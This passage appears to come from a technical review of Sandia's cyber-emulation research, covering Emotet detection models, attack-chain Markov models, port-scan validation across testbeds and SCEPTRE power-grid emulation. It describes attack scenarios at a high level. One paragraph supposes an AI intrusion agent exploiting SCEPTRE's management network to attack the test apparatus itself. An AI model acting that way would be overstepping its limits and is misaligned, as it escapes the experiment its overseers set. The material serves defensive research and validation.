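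The aim was to find out how much work a cluster can handle before contention starts to distort the results, and how much before the distortion makes them unusable. These limits would depend on the workload. Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) describe in *WiP* how Sandia's SECURE program later looked for signs of overload in measurements from the physical servers.

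## Sandia's SECURE program: estimating malware detection from few runs

Few research groups can run an emulation 10,000 times, as Crussell's team did. Sandia's SECURE team tried to get dependable answers from a few hundred runs by combining emulation with models that need less computing power. Pinar and colleagues divide the program into three parts. The team used emulation to gather evidence about networks under attack. They used uncertainty quantification, which works out how uncertain inputs and random variation affect the results, to judge how far to trust that evidence. They used adversarial optimization to search for the most damaging attacks and the best defences. In one example, the team calculated where to put seven extra sensors in the network of a small power grid. With assumed detection rates, the sensors reduced an attacker's best chance of causing a large power cut without being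 detected from 72 to 24 percent.

All three parts used the same attack scenario. Malware infects an office computer at a power company and opens a channel to the attacker's server on the Internet. The attacker then moves to a workstation in the control centre and runs the port scan from the first section to find vulnerable remote terminal units, the devices that control substation equipment. The attacker runs CrashOverride on those units, and customers lose power. CrashOverride is the malware presumed to be behind the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. The early steps follow the known methods of the hacking group APT3.

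### Malware messages in ordinary traffic

The program's most detailed study covers command and control, the exchange of messages between malware and the attacker's server. The team chose Emotet, which first appeared in 2014 as a tool for attacking bank accounts and later infected more than a million computers. They wanted to know how soon Snort would detect Emotet's messages and how much ordinary traffic would interfere with detection.

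The emulation described in *SECURE Overview* (Pinar, 2021) had only four virtual machines. A Python program sent packets that imitated the structure, encryption and timing of Emotet's messages, and another produced ordinary traffic between a client and a server. To save machines, a single generator sent the combined traffic of all the infected computers. Snort inspected the packets using rules written for Emotet.

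The experiment therefore ran the real Snort on traffic from imitation malware and imitation users. This made the traffic safe and easy to adjust, but the imitation malware had the same limits as a simulation. It couldn't show, for example, how Emotet reacts when its server stops responding.

Snort raises an alert when a packet matches one of its rules, but it misses some malicious packets and raises false alarms over some harmless ones. When packets arrive faster than Snort can inspect them, the excess goes through unexamined, which the team compared to a water filter with a bypass valve. At the lowest capacity in the study, 100,000 bytes per second, Snort could inspect about 500 packets of 200 bytes each second. If 1,000 such packets arrived in a second, it would fail to inspect about half of them, including about half of Emotet's.

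### A Poisson model of the alerts

The team also built a mathematical model that treats packets as arriving at random moments with a known average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. As long as Snort keeps up, the average number of alerts per second is roughly

λ = d(mf + bg)

where *m* is the number of malware packets per second and *f* the fraction of them that carry a recognizable Emotet signature. For ordinary traffic, *b* is the number of packets per second and *g* the fraction that happen to match the signature. Snort catches a fraction *d* of all matching packets, about 0.95 in tests that included recordings of real Emotet traffic.

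In one set of runs, the team used 20 malware packets per second, of which 12.5 percent carried the signature, and 1,000 ordinary packets, of which 0.1 percent did. That gives λ = 0.95 × (2.5 + 1), or about 3.3 alerts per second, of which two in seven are false. The probability of at least *k* alerts within *t* seconds is

P = 1 − Σ e^(−λt) (λt)^j / j!, summed over j = 0 to k − 1

The full model also covers a Snort that drops packets, in which case the alerts level off as it reaches capacity.

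The team calibrated the model on some emulation runs and compared its estimates with the results of others. *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model*, the journal version of the study, reports that the estimates mostly fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the emulation's averages, with and without dropped packets. The model was 70 to 3,000 times faster than the emulation.

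Pinar and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of alerts at each time step with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. This probability, the p-value, never fell below 0.1 in their example, so the test found no significant difference.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because with few runs the test can miss a real difference, and it is less sensitive when the data are whole numbers, such as alert counts. Some of the agreement also came from giving the traffic generators and the model the same packet rates and signature fractions. The emulation ran the real Snort, so it was a more demanding check of how well the model approximated Snort's behavior under load.

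### Which inputs matter most

The model has 12 uncertain inputs, far too many to explore by emulation. To find the important ones, the team used a polynomial chaos expansion, which approximates the number of alerts, *A*, by a sum of polynomials in the inputs:

A ≈ c₀ + c₁Ψ₁ + c₂Ψ₂ + …

Each Ψ involves one or more inputs. Statisticians choose the polynomials so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of *A* is then c₁² + c₂² + …, and the share due to one input alone is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain only that input, divided by the total. Some inputs, such as the number of infected computers, take only whole-number values. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncertainty Quantification* describes polynomials tailored to such inputs. The team added these polynomials to the open-source package PyApprox.

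The team fitted a third-degree expansion to 3,000 runs of the mathematical model. Emulating 3,000 settings, with ten replicates of each, would have taken eight weeks. The number of infected computers explained 87 percent of the variance in total alerts after five seconds. The variance in false alarms came mainly from the fraction of ordinary packets that match the signature (51 percent) and the amount of ordinary traffic (20 percent). Most of the rest came from these two acting together, since the number of false alarms depends on their product.

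These percentages depend on how widely each input varies, so they are not fixed properties of Snort. In the screening, the number of infected computers ranged from 0 to 10. In the emulation runs that followed, malware traffic ranged only from 10 to 20 packets per second, and 1 to 2.5 percent of those packets carried the signature, compared with 10 to 20 percent in the screening. In those runs, ordinary traffic varied by a factor of 30 and its signature fraction by a factor of 80. By the formula for λ, false alarms would then account for about 90 percent of the variance in the average alert rate.

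### Correcting 40 settings with thousands of model runs

For those emulation runs, the team varied Snort's memory and the four traffic quantities in the formula. They sampled 40 combinations and ran each one ten times. At 162 seconds each, the 400 runs would take 18 hours in sequence. The mathematical model covered the same 40 combinations in 0.4 seconds.

Running several copies at once would save time if they didn't slow one another down. In slides from August 2021, Pinar called tests of this inconclusive because even 25 copies on one server showed no clear sign of overload. The final report, a month later, says overload occurred at 20 copies.

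Even with ten replicates each, 40 settings give only a rough average, because they may by chance include too much heavy traffic. The team corrected for this with a multifidelity estimator, which combines an expensive, realistic model with a cheap one:

Q = H₄₀ + α(L₄₀ − L_many)

Here H₄₀ is the emulation's average number of alerts over the 40 settings, L₄₀ is the mathematical model's average over the same 40, and L_many is the model's average over a much larger random sample. If L₄₀ is higher than L_many, the 40 settings were probably unusual, and H₄₀ is probably too high as well. The correction should then lower the estimate, so α has to be negative.

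Pinar and colleagues write that α approaches 1 at later times, but in their printed formula it should approach −1. Swiler and colleagues include the minus sign in their version. With two perfectly matched models, α = +1 would quadruple the variance of the estimate, while α = −1 would remove almost all of it. The error is probably only in the text, because the team's estimates did become more precise.

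The gain depends on how closely the two models agree about which settings produce many alerts. Let σ_H and σ_L be the standard deviations of the emulation's and the model's results across settings, and ρ the correlation between them. If the large sample is big enough for its average to be almost exact, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Q) = (σ_H² + 2αρσ_Hσ_L + α²σ_L²) / 40

This is smallest when α = −ρσ_H/σ_L, which gives

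Var(Q) = (1 − ρ²) σ_H² / 40

The estimate from emulation alone has a variance of σ_H²/40, so the correction multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25 percent of the variance, but 0.9 removes 81 percent and 0.98 removes 96 percent. The low-fidelity model can be inaccurate and still be useful. If it always predicted half the true number of alerts, it would have a correlation of 1 and remove all of the variance, with α = −2.

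An earlier test fits the formula. Swiler and colleagues combined their web-traffic emulation, mentioned in the first section, with two ns-3 simulations whose correlations with it were 0.86 and 0.90. The formula predicts reductions of 74 and 81 percent, and the team reported a fourfold reduction, or 75 percent. The simulation with the higher correlation also needed less computation because it handled one request instead of ten.

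In the Emotet study, the best large sample had 86,840 model settings. Running them took about half the computing time of one emulation setting with its ten replicates.

The team also tried a harder case, in which each model run produced a random number of alerts instead of the exact average, as a simulator with random traffic would. The extra randomness weakens the correlation, so each setting has to be repeated, which takes time. The team chose 274 repeats per setting. The model runs then took about as much time as three more emulation settings and cut the variance by roughly 70 to 97 percent, depending on the time step. With ten repeats per setting and the same total time, the variance fell by about 60 to 95 percent.

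Three more emulation settings would have reduced the variance by only 7 percent. Matching the multifidelity result with emulation alone would take about 130 to 1,300 settings, or 60 to 600 hours. The multifidelity method reduced the variance more at later times, when the two models were more closely correlated. At those times, the standard deviation across settings was about 92 percent of the average, so 40 settings gave a standard error of about 15 percent of the average. A 97 percent cut in variance would bring the standard error below 3 percent.

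This precision applies only to the emulation's average. If an emulated Snort drops packets that a physical one would inspect, the estimator reproduces that error with a narrower margin of uncertainty. Building the fast model also takes expertise and its own budget, according to Pinar's slides. For AI intrusion agents, the method would help only if a fast model could predict which networks are difficult for an agent, which the formula for λ cannot do.

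### From one stage to the whole attack

A power company needs to know the chance that the whole attack succeeds, not just that Snort misses Emotet. For this the team used a Markov model, which tracks the attacker's position as Crussell's chains tracked system calls, with no memory of earlier steps. Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, give these probabilities for each hour:

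| Attacker's position | Back to start | Stays | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2. Email delivered | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3. User follows the link | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 4. Malware runs | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5. Finding the control workstation's address | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 6. Command and control | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 7. Moving to the workstation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
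| 8. Finding terminal units | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 9. Ready to attack | 0.05 | 0.95 | – |

Detection at any point sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker who stays in place gets another chance, so the probability of eventually getting past position 3 is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.65), or about 0.25. Multiplying the equivalent figures for positions 2 to 8 gives

0.95 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.39 ≈ 0.04

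About one attempt in 25 therefore reaches position 9 undetected. The attacker can always try again, so it eventually succeeds, after about 100 hours on average. It then stays ready for an average of 20 hours before the defender notices. Doubling the detection rate at position 9 would halve that period, and Pinar and colleagues conclude that detection there is the most cost-effective. Outkin and colleagues caution that if detection there fails, the defender has no later chance to stop the attack.

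These probabilities came from published research and expert opinion, and Outkin and colleagues call them rough approximations. SECURE's experiments replaced two of them. For command and control, the team counted ten or more alerts as a detection. Snort reached that number within 16 seconds with probability 0.565, or 0.372 when it was overloaded and dropping packets. For finding terminal units, a port-scanning experiment gave a detection probability of 0.69. The chance of passing both stages unseen is then

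(1 − 0.565) × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 percent. With the overloaded Snort, it is 0.628 × 0.31, or 19.5 percent.

The expert estimate for command and control was a 5 percent chance of detection within an hour, while the emulation gave 56.5 percent within 16 seconds. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the emulated Snort had rules written for this malware and the experiment left out the people who have to read the alerts and act on them.

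The threshold of ten alerts stands in for those people, and the result depends heavily on it. If the alerts follow the Poisson model, a probability of 0.565 corresponds to an average of 10.2 alerts in 16 seconds, so the threshold was almost exactly at the average, where small changes matter most. The overloaded Snort's 0.372 corresponds to about 8.7 alerts, only 15 percent fewer. With a threshold of five, both would have detected the malware more than 90 percent of the time.

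### Independent stages and fixed tactics

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the malware's messages count toward detection only during the 16 seconds of the command-and-control stage. But there is no reason for the messages to stop then, and the scan takes at least another 30 seconds. If they continued at the same rate for 16 more seconds and the defender kept counting, the average would reach about 20 alerts, and the chance of staying below ten would fall from 43.5 percent to less than 1 percent.

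Even if the malware does go quiet, the two stages may share causes. Suppose half of all networks are well run and half are neglected, and an attacker's chances of passing the first and second stages are 23.5 and 11 percent in well-run networks and 63.5 and 51 percent in neglected ones. The averages are still 43.5 and 31 percent, but the chance of passing both stages is 17.5 percent, rather than the 13.5 percent expected if the stages were independent. If we know only the two measured probabilities and not how the stages are related, the chance of passing both could be anywhere from 0 to 31 percent.

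The model's other source of data has a similar problem. The research organization MITRE tested twelve vendors' security products against an imitation of APT3, and Outkin and colleagues used the fraction of products that detected a step as the probability of detecting it. But a company usually relies on one product, which will tend to catch or miss the same technique every time. An attacker who fails against it once may keep failing, whereas in the Markov model every new attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

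The model also assumes an "eager" attacker, who begins each step as soon as the previous one is complete and never changes tactics. Outkin and colleagues compared two versions of the APT3 attack against their most capable defender. One had about a 20 percent chance of going straight through undetected and the other about 6 percent, so an attacker who learned which worked better and switched to it could more than triple that chance.

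Outkin and colleagues point out that adding states to a Markov model can give it a memory. But the number of states grows quickly. Recording whether each of five tactics has already failed would turn nine states into 288, and each would need its own probabilities.

An AI intrusion agent would be especially hard to describe this way because it chooses its tactics as it goes. Running each attack from start to finish in one emulation avoids assuming that the stages are independent, but it takes many runs. Estimating a true success rate of 4 percent with a standard error of one percentage point, for example, would take nearly 400 complete attempts.

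## Sandia's SECURE program: port scanning, overload and reproduction

In the Emotet study, the SECURE team used the emulation as the standard for judging a simpler model. For the port scan described in the first section, the team also tested the emulation itself by overloading it on purpose, helping another laboratory rebuild it, and comparing it with real equipment.

The intruder again scans with Nmap, and Snort again raises an alarm after five refusals within 60 seconds. The 24 devices are spread over eight substations. Vugrin and colleagues recorded when the alarm went off and how many ports Nmap had found by each second. They tried a fast scan that probed six devices at a time with a 5-second delay and a slow one that probed four at a time with a 10-second delay.

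Scanning slowly gave the attacker little advantage. Pinar and colleagues give a detection probability of 0.69 within 30 seconds for the fast scan and 0.70 within 61 seconds for the slow one. By the counting formula in the first section, a probability of about 0.7 means the scan has reached about 15 of the 24 devices. Even the slow scan seems to have reached that many within Snort's 60-second window. A scan slow enough to be certain of escaping detection would cover four devices a minute and take at least five minutes.

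Identical settings gave different results mainly because Nmap shuffled the order of the devices and the team randomly dropped 10 percent of packets to imitate an imperfect network. The team also ran a version with a fixed order and no lost packets. Any variation left in that version comes from the machines' timing, so it is a good test for overload.

### From 1 to 50 copies on one server

In *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics* (2022), Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues ran up to 50 copies of the fixed-order experiment at once on a server with 64 logical processor cores. Each copy has 27 virtual machines, so 50 copies put about 21 on each core. The team planned about 400 runs for each number of copies, from 400 single runs to eight batches of 50. They removed about 5 percent of the runs because of missing or corrupt data, which left 3,038.

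With up to 10 copies, the average alarm time did not differ significantly from that of a single copy. With 20, 33 and 50 copies, the alarm came later on average and the times varied more, with a long tail of very late alarms at 50. Ten copies are 270 virtual machines, or about four per core, so moderate oversubscription did no visible harm to this experiment and cut the waiting time by about 90 percent.

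Copies in the same batch share a server and probably slow down together, so the 400 runs at 50 copies are closer to eight independent observations than to 400. This makes the statistics somewhat less certain. The shift at 50 copies was still large enough to be clear, but a smaller shift at 10 copies would be easier to miss.

A researcher with a larger experiment may not know in advance how many copies are too many. Thorpe's team therefore looked for measurements that would reveal a bad run. They counted a run as good if its alarm time fell within the middle 95 percent of the single-copy times, then tried three filters:

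| Measurement | A run passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System load, the number of processes running on the server | it never exceeds 64 | Remaining runs matched the single-copy runs well, but more bad runs got through |
| Throughput, the experiment's network traffic | it averages at least 250 kilobytes per second | Matched well, but the filter discarded more good runs |
| Stolen cycles, the time a virtual machine spends waiting for a physical processor | there are none | Better than no filter, but a poorer match than the other two |

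All three filters discarded many good runs, especially when many copies ran together. The throughput filter may have done so partly because the team set its threshold at the average for single copies, which roughly half of even the single-copy runs would fail to meet. System load is a one-minute average, but the runs lasted only seconds, so a high value may partly reflect the previous run.

The Emotet experiment needed different limits. It had only four virtual machines, and at first the results looked the same however many copies the team ran. Their system could not run 50 or more copies, so they halved the server's processing power, and overload appeared at about 20. This probably explains why Pinar's August 2021 slides reported no clear overload and the final report did. The best limit for system load was 14, less than half the number of remaining cores. Users will have to recalibrate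 these filters for each new experiment.

That calibration also assumes that a single copy gives the right answer. A large network might overload a server even when it runs alone, and Crussell and colleagues had found that one client-server pair was sometimes slower than several running together. Thorpe and colleagues also saw marked differences between servers that should have been alike.

Discarding high-load runs could bias the results for AI intrusion agents. An agent that scans quickly or cracks passwords creates much of the load itself, so the filter would tend to remove the most aggressive attacks. Repeating all the trials with fewer copies per server would be safer.

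### What Texas A&M could not find in the paper

A group at Texas A&M University rebuilt the experiment on its own testbed, which uses the Common Open Research Emulator (CORE). CORE represents each computer as a container, and all the containers ran inside one virtual machine with 16 processors and 32 GB of memory. Sandia had given each computer its own virtual machine. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* that the two sites used the same versions of Nmap and Snort and ran each scenario 100 times.

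Even with Sandia's configuration files, the Texas group had to ask for details. The original paper covered only random scans, so it gave no order for a fixed one and did not specify which devices had open ports. It mentioned that iptables, the Linux packet filter, dropped the packets, but left out the rule:

```
iptables -A INPUT -p tcp -m statistic --mode random --probability 0.10 -j DROP
```

This rule randomly discards a tenth of the TCP packets that arrive at a machine. If every machine has the rule, the device can drop the probe and the scanner can drop the reply, so 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, of exchanges fail. Someone who read "10 percent packet loss" as one failed exchange in ten would therefore build a different experiment.

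The most troublesome omission was whether to restart Snort between runs, which one group did and the other did not. Snort counts each refusal for 60 seconds, so without a restart, three refusals at the end of one run meant that two more could set off the alarm if the next run began soon afterwards. The alarm times at the two sites differed noticeably until the groups exchanged their packet recordings and found the cause.

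In slides also titled *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, Tarman, Swiler and colleagues (2021) warn that it can be hard to tell whether a small difference comes from the testbed or from a mistake in copying the experiment. They recommend public collections of network descriptions, software and scripts, such as SEARCCH, a shared catalogue for cybersecurity researchers. Some obstacles to reproducing experiments have since become smaller. SCORCH, which ran Sandia's side of the experiment, was not open source in 2022 but now comes with phenix's apps. In 2023, Huang and colleagues published the data from their later comparison.

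### Four measures of agreement

At each second of the scan, each site has a set of port counts, one from every run. Huang's paper shows how to compare two such sets, using an example with invented numbers. After 20 seconds, 200 of 1,000 runs in Texas have found no open port and 600 have found one, compared with 250 and 630 at Sandia. The share of runs that have found no open port is 20 percent in Texas and 25 percent at Sandia, and the share that have found at most one is 80 percent in Texas and 88 percent at Sandia. The cumulative shares for higher counts are assumed to be equal.

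The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between these cumulative shares, here 0.08. The area metric adds up all the gaps, which gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Its unit is ports, and in this example it equals the difference between the two averages. With *n* runs at each site, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a significant difference at the 5 percent level if the largest gap exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

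This is 0.19 for 100 runs and 0.06 for 1,000. A gap of 0.08 would therefore be significant with 1,000 runs per site but not with 100.

Tarman's team also tried the t-test, which compares averages relative to the spread of the data, and the relative Hausdorff distance, a measure from the study of large graphs. The Hausdorff measure shows how far one curve has to shift proportionally, both horizontally and vertically, to meet the other.

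| Measure | Fixed order, no lost packets | Random order, 10 percent loss |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | Complete agreement | p-values varied widely from second to second |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Complete agreement | p-values stayed above 0.05 |
| Area metric | Complete agreement | Small differences throughout |
| Relative Hausdorff distance | Complete agreement | Jumped to 1.0 or more as soon as the curves separated |

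The relative Hausdorff distance performed poorly because port counts are small whole numbers. If a step occurs at one port on one curve and at two ports on the other, the relative difference is 100 percent, no matter how few runs cause it. Tarman and colleagues preferred the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the area metric together, because the test has an accepted threshold and the area metric measures the size of the difference.

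With 100 runs per site, the test could have missed gaps of up to 19 percentage points, so the agreement in the random scenarios is weaker evidence than it appears. In the slow random scan, the average number of ports found differed by as much as 0.2 at some moments. That difference is probably too small to matter to a defender, but the area metric and the averages support this conclusion better than the p-values do.

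Alarm times show the opposite problem. In the fast scan with no randomness, the two sites' alarms differed by only milliseconds, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0 because each site's times were too tightly clustered to overlap with the other's. In the slow random scan, alarm times varied by tens of seconds, but the test found no significant difference (p = 0.155). A difference of milliseconds would not matter to a power company, so here too researchers need to set a tolerance in advance.

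### Real relays in a partly emulated network

Two emulators can agree and still share an error, so the SECURE team also ran the scan on physical servers in Sandia's Carnac cluster. Pinar and colleagues report that the port discoveries and Snort's detection times matched the emulation very well, though they give no figures. They attribute the match partly to the physical and virtual machines running identical operating systems. The comparison is good evidence that virtualization did not distort the scan, but an ordinary server is a poor substitute for a substation device.

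Huang and colleagues did the physical runs on equipment at Texas A&M. One automation controller and three protective relays, which disconnect faulty lines, served as the four devices with open ports, and CORE emulated the other 20. Each site ran every scenario 1,000 times. A physical run took three minutes for a fast scan and five for a slow one, including the gap before the next run, so the eight scenarios needed about 22 days. The Texas group had only one set of devices, so it could not save time by doing several runs at once.

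In the fixed-order scenarios, the two sites found exactly the same number of ports at every second. With random order and lost packets, the p-values stayed above 0.05 throughout, this time with enough runs to detect a gap of about 6 percentage points. Agreement at the end of each scan means little, because nearly every run has found all four open ports by then. In the middle of the scan, where the comparison is more informative, the real devices responded to Nmap much as the virtual machines did, despite their limited processors.

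When Huang's team drew 500 new samples from the same data, the lowest 5 percent of p-values fell below 0.05 for much of the fast scan and between about 75 and 120 seconds in the slow one. They attribute this to the small number of possible counts, from zero to four. Resampling also adds noise, so these low values are weak evidence of a real difference.

A more serious limitation is that Snort's alarm depends on refusals from devices with closed ports, and those devices were emulated at both sites. The real relays and controller sent no refusals to Nmap. Some of the weaker agreement between the sites was in the closed-port results, between 80 and 130 seconds into the slow scan, and differences between real and virtual devices cannot explain it. The teams also ran out of time to compare alarm times, so this experiment supports the emulation's results for what the attacker finds but not for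 when the defender notices.

The emulation also left out an access restriction on the physical equipment. The real relays and controller accepted connections only from the control centre's own controller, so at first Nmap could not scan them. Huang's team added the Nmap laptop to the devices' lists of approved computers. They explain that a real attacker would have to impersonate the approved controller instead. This was a sensible way to get comparable data, but it meant changing the real devices to match the model they were supposed to test. Without that change, the comparison would have shown that the emulated network was much easier to scan than the real one.

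Another difference was that the team could not make the relays drop packets, so they applied the 10 percent loss only to packets arriving at the laptop. If the iptables rule worked as written on Sandia's machines, 19 percent of exchanges failed there, compared with 10 percent in Texas. Nmap repeats unanswered probes, which would hide some of the effect, but Huang and colleagues do not estimate how much. They also had to fix a monitoring port on the network switch that copied every packet twice, doubling the number of alerts.

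### From single steps to a whole attack

Pinar and colleagues turned this experience into a workflow of seven steps:

1. Ask a specific question, such as how many alerts Snort will raise in 60 seconds during a given scan.
2. Choose the kind of model that offers enough realism, scale and speed to answer it.
3. Build the model.
4. Validate it against a more realistic model, or an independent one of similar realism.
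5. Choose the inputs to vary and the number of replicates, then run the experiment.
6. Analyse the results, and return to step 3 if they differ from the benchmark by orders of magnitude.
7. Document the work in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The order matters most at step 4, because a researcher who validates a model only after seeing the results may be tempted to accept whatever agrees with them. For step 5, the team recommends at least ten combinations of settings for each input that varies. Their own Emotet study varied five inputs and used 40 combinations, slightly fewer than the recommended 50. The trouble at Texas A&M shows that step 7 is harder than it sounds, because the original team had no reason to think about the details that were missing.

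For an attack with many steps, Pinar and colleagues recommend validating each step alone, then groups of steps, and finally the full attack. They call this the current best practice, as there is no standard method. Their physical comparisons covered only single-step validation, using the port scan. They joined the steps in a Markov model to estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

Small errors can compound along such a chain. If an emulation overstated the chance of passing each of seven stages by 10 percent, it would overstate the chance of passing all seven by a factor of 1.1⁷, or nearly two. The error at each stage might still be small enough to pass a reasonable validation test.

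A model can reproduce each step of an attack correctly and still get the links between steps wrong. In Texas, the scan's success depended on whether the attacker could pose as an approved controller, which depends on the attacker's earlier actions. Restarting Snort between runs was correct for measuring the scan alone, but in a continuous attack Snort keeps running and may already have counted suspicious packets from the previous stage. Only a test of several steps together would reveal such effects. Single-step tests are still worthwhile because they help locate the fault when a full attack gives the wrong result, and because errors in different steps can cancel out and make a faulty model look accurate.

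An AI intrusion agent could also skip a step that has been validated. On the control centre's workstation, it might find the devices' addresses in a configuration file and never run Nmap. Whether that works depends on which files the emulated workstation contains, and validating port scanning would not involve checking them.

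## SCEPTRE: emulating power grids and industrial plants

The port scan and the Emotet messages in SECURE's experiments were steps toward cutting off electricity. An attack on a control system matters mainly through its effect on physical equipment, which a network of virtual machines lacks. Sandia's SCEPTRE software therefore connects emulated control networks to a running simulation of the physical process. If an intruder commands an emulated controller to open a circuit breaker, the simulation calculates which power lines then overload and what the operator's instruments will show.

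Wright (2019), in *SCEPTRE*, explains why Sandia combined the two. Bench tests of a single device miss effects that appear only in a larger system, and network simulators don't easily show how a network event affects the plant. The office computers matter too. The overview by Sahakian, Abate and colleagues (2025), also titled *SCEPTRE*, cites the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which stopped the flow of fuel even though the attackers may never have reached the control equipment.

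Operators monitor and control industrial equipment through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. Field devices are the sensors, controllers and other electronics at the equipment. A remote terminal unit (RTU) sends measurements from a site such as a substation to the control centre and carries out the commands it receives back. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its own control program, for example to close a valve when a tank is full. Hardware-in-the-loop means wiring a real device into a virtual experiment, so that it responds to the simulated process as if it were installed in the plant.

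### The layers of a SCEPTRE model

The process simulation, which Sandia calls the solver, is at the bottom. For power grids, it can be a commercial program such as PowerWorld, or the free PyPower. Sandia has also modelled refineries, water treatment, gas pipelines and railway signals.

A solver can be very simple. Sandia National Laboratories' *End-Process Simulations* gives a Python example of a heater that moves the temperature one degree per step toward a set point. The example starts at 25 degrees with a set point of 100, but a sign error in the stored difference between the two makes the temperature fall to 24 degrees before it rises. The physics needs to be verified separately, because an RTU would report the 24 degrees correctly and the network traffic would look normal.

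The next layer, the provider, passes data between the solver and the field devices. It publishes the state of the process, and each device subscribes to the values its sensors would measure in a real plant. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The SCEPTRE User App*, this data travels on a separate management network, which replaces the wires between a device and its equipment. Traffic between the control centre and the field devices uses the experiment network, where an intruder or a defender would see it.

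The virtual field devices can also run control logic. In Sandia's model of a waterway lock, two RTUs operate the gates and valves. When a boat approaches from the lower side, one RTU drains the lock until the water level inside is within 0.1 units of the level outside, then opens the lower gate.

Field devices and control centres communicate through industrial protocols. Modbus is an old, simple protocol for reading and writing numbered registers, and DNP3 is common among electric utilities. SCEPTRE's versions follow the published specifications and use the standard ports, so ordinary security tools and real devices can work with them.

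The top layer is the operator's software, and SCEPTRE uses commercial products for it. Setting these up by hand is slow, so SCEPTRE generates most of their configuration files, though someone still has to draw the operator's display. phenix then starts the whole model.

### One command, from the screen to a breaker and back

Suppose an operator wants to open a breaker at a substation. In SCEPTRE's standard arrangement, the command takes this route:

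1. The operator clicks on the breaker in the human-machine interface, or HMI, the display that shows the state of the plant. Here it is a web page from the SCADA server.
2. The SCADA server passes the request to an OPC server, which translates between the operator's software and the protocols of the various field devices.
3. The OPC server sends a DNP3 command across the experiment network, through any emulated routers and firewalls, to the RTU.
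4. The RTU sends the breaker's new position to the provider over the management network.
5. The provider updates the solver, which recalculates the voltages and power flows.
6. The provider publishes the new state to all the field devices, so RTUs at other substations also register the change.
7. The OPC server collects the new values, and the SCADA server shows the breaker as open.

An intruder can send the RTU a command directly at step 3, or interfere at step 7 so that the operator sees false values. *Open-Source Emulation Platform for Hands-on Cyber Attack Training and Experimentation* (Hahn, Valme and colleagues, 2023) describes a course from Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory in which students attack a simulated nuclear plant in both ways, by changing values in the PLCs' memory and intercepting the traffic to the HMI. They then redesign the network and try the same attacks again.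 The course uses minimega, which lets students change the network while it is running.

Steps 4 to 6 have no exact counterpart in a real plant. A real RTU is wired only to its own equipment, but a virtual one also has a network connection to the provider. An intruder who took over the RTU's operating system could find this connection and might use it to change equipment elsewhere on the grid. An AI intrusion agent that did so would be attacking the test apparatus instead of the modelled plant, so researchers would need to block that route or at least monitor it.

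### Keeping the simulation in step with the clock

The emulated computers run in real time, so the process simulation must too. A simulation that runs faster than real time can be paused to stay in step, but Sahakian and colleagues warn that a slower one is difficult to integrate.

Suppose a solver needs three seconds to calculate one second of a grid's behaviour. After a minute, the simulated grid would be 40 seconds behind the computers. Protective relays would also measure events in the grid as lasting three times too long. A relay set to disconnect a line after half a second of low voltage should ignore a 0.2-second dip, but the dip would last 0.6 seconds by the relay's clock, and the relay would disconnect a healthy line.

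SCEPTRE originally avoided the problem by simplifying the physics. Stamp, Hart and Richardson (2015), in *Integration of Dynamic Simulation for Infrastructure and Full Hardware Testing Capability into SCEPTRE*, explain that it calculated a series of load flows, each of which gives the voltages and currents after the grid has settled. This is quick, but it leaves out the swings in frequency and voltage before the grid settles. During those swings, relays may disconnect more lines and generators, so the grid may never reach the state that the load flow predicts. In one earlier Sandia study, the model showed the overloads and low voltages after an attack tripped several lines and generators, but not the frequency swings. When a load flow had no solution, SCEPTRE stopped with an error.

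Stamp and colleagues proposed using load flows for most events and switching to a slower dynamic simulation when swings might trigger further action. The experiment would pause during the calculation, which is acceptable for many analyses but disrupts training exercises and devices that depend on the actual time of day. For training, they suggested calculating the responses in advance and limiting the red team, the people playing the attackers, to a fixed sequence of actions. This would not work for an AI intrusion agent that chooses its own actions.

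SCEPTRE now also works with RTDS and OPAL-RT, simulators that calculate fast changes in a grid in real time. It can record the difference in milliseconds between the RTDS clock and its own, so researchers can check timing directly.

### Generic devices and real ones

SCEPTRE's virtual field devices don't represent any particular manufacturer's product. Sahakian and colleagues write that they have all the functionality of real ones, while Wright, in his slides, calls them "low fidelity" and uses "high fidelity" only for the protocols. Both descriptions make sense if functionality means measuring, controlling and communicating. But intruders often rely on things that aren't in any specification, such as a default password, a forgotten maintenance service or a bug in the firmware (the software built into a device). A generic RTU can't show whether a manufacturer implemented DNP3 incorrectly.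 It would also lack the access restriction that at first kept Nmap from scanning the real relays in Texas.

Generic devices can be good enough when the weak point is the network around them. Wright reports a study that used SCEPTRE to compare several defences for solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid and can help regulate its voltage. The defences included encryption and dividing the network into segments. A red team then attacked by recording and replaying commands, intercepting traffic and flooding devices. One encryption device had no password, and the red team used it to reach the rest of the network and attack every inverter. This set-up error, not a flaw in the encryption, made the security scores differ from those expected.

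When the device itself matters, researchers can wire in a real one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware-in-the-Loop* describes two levels of connection. For the first, the researcher plugs the device into a spare network port on a physical server and adds that port to the experiment's virtual switch:

```
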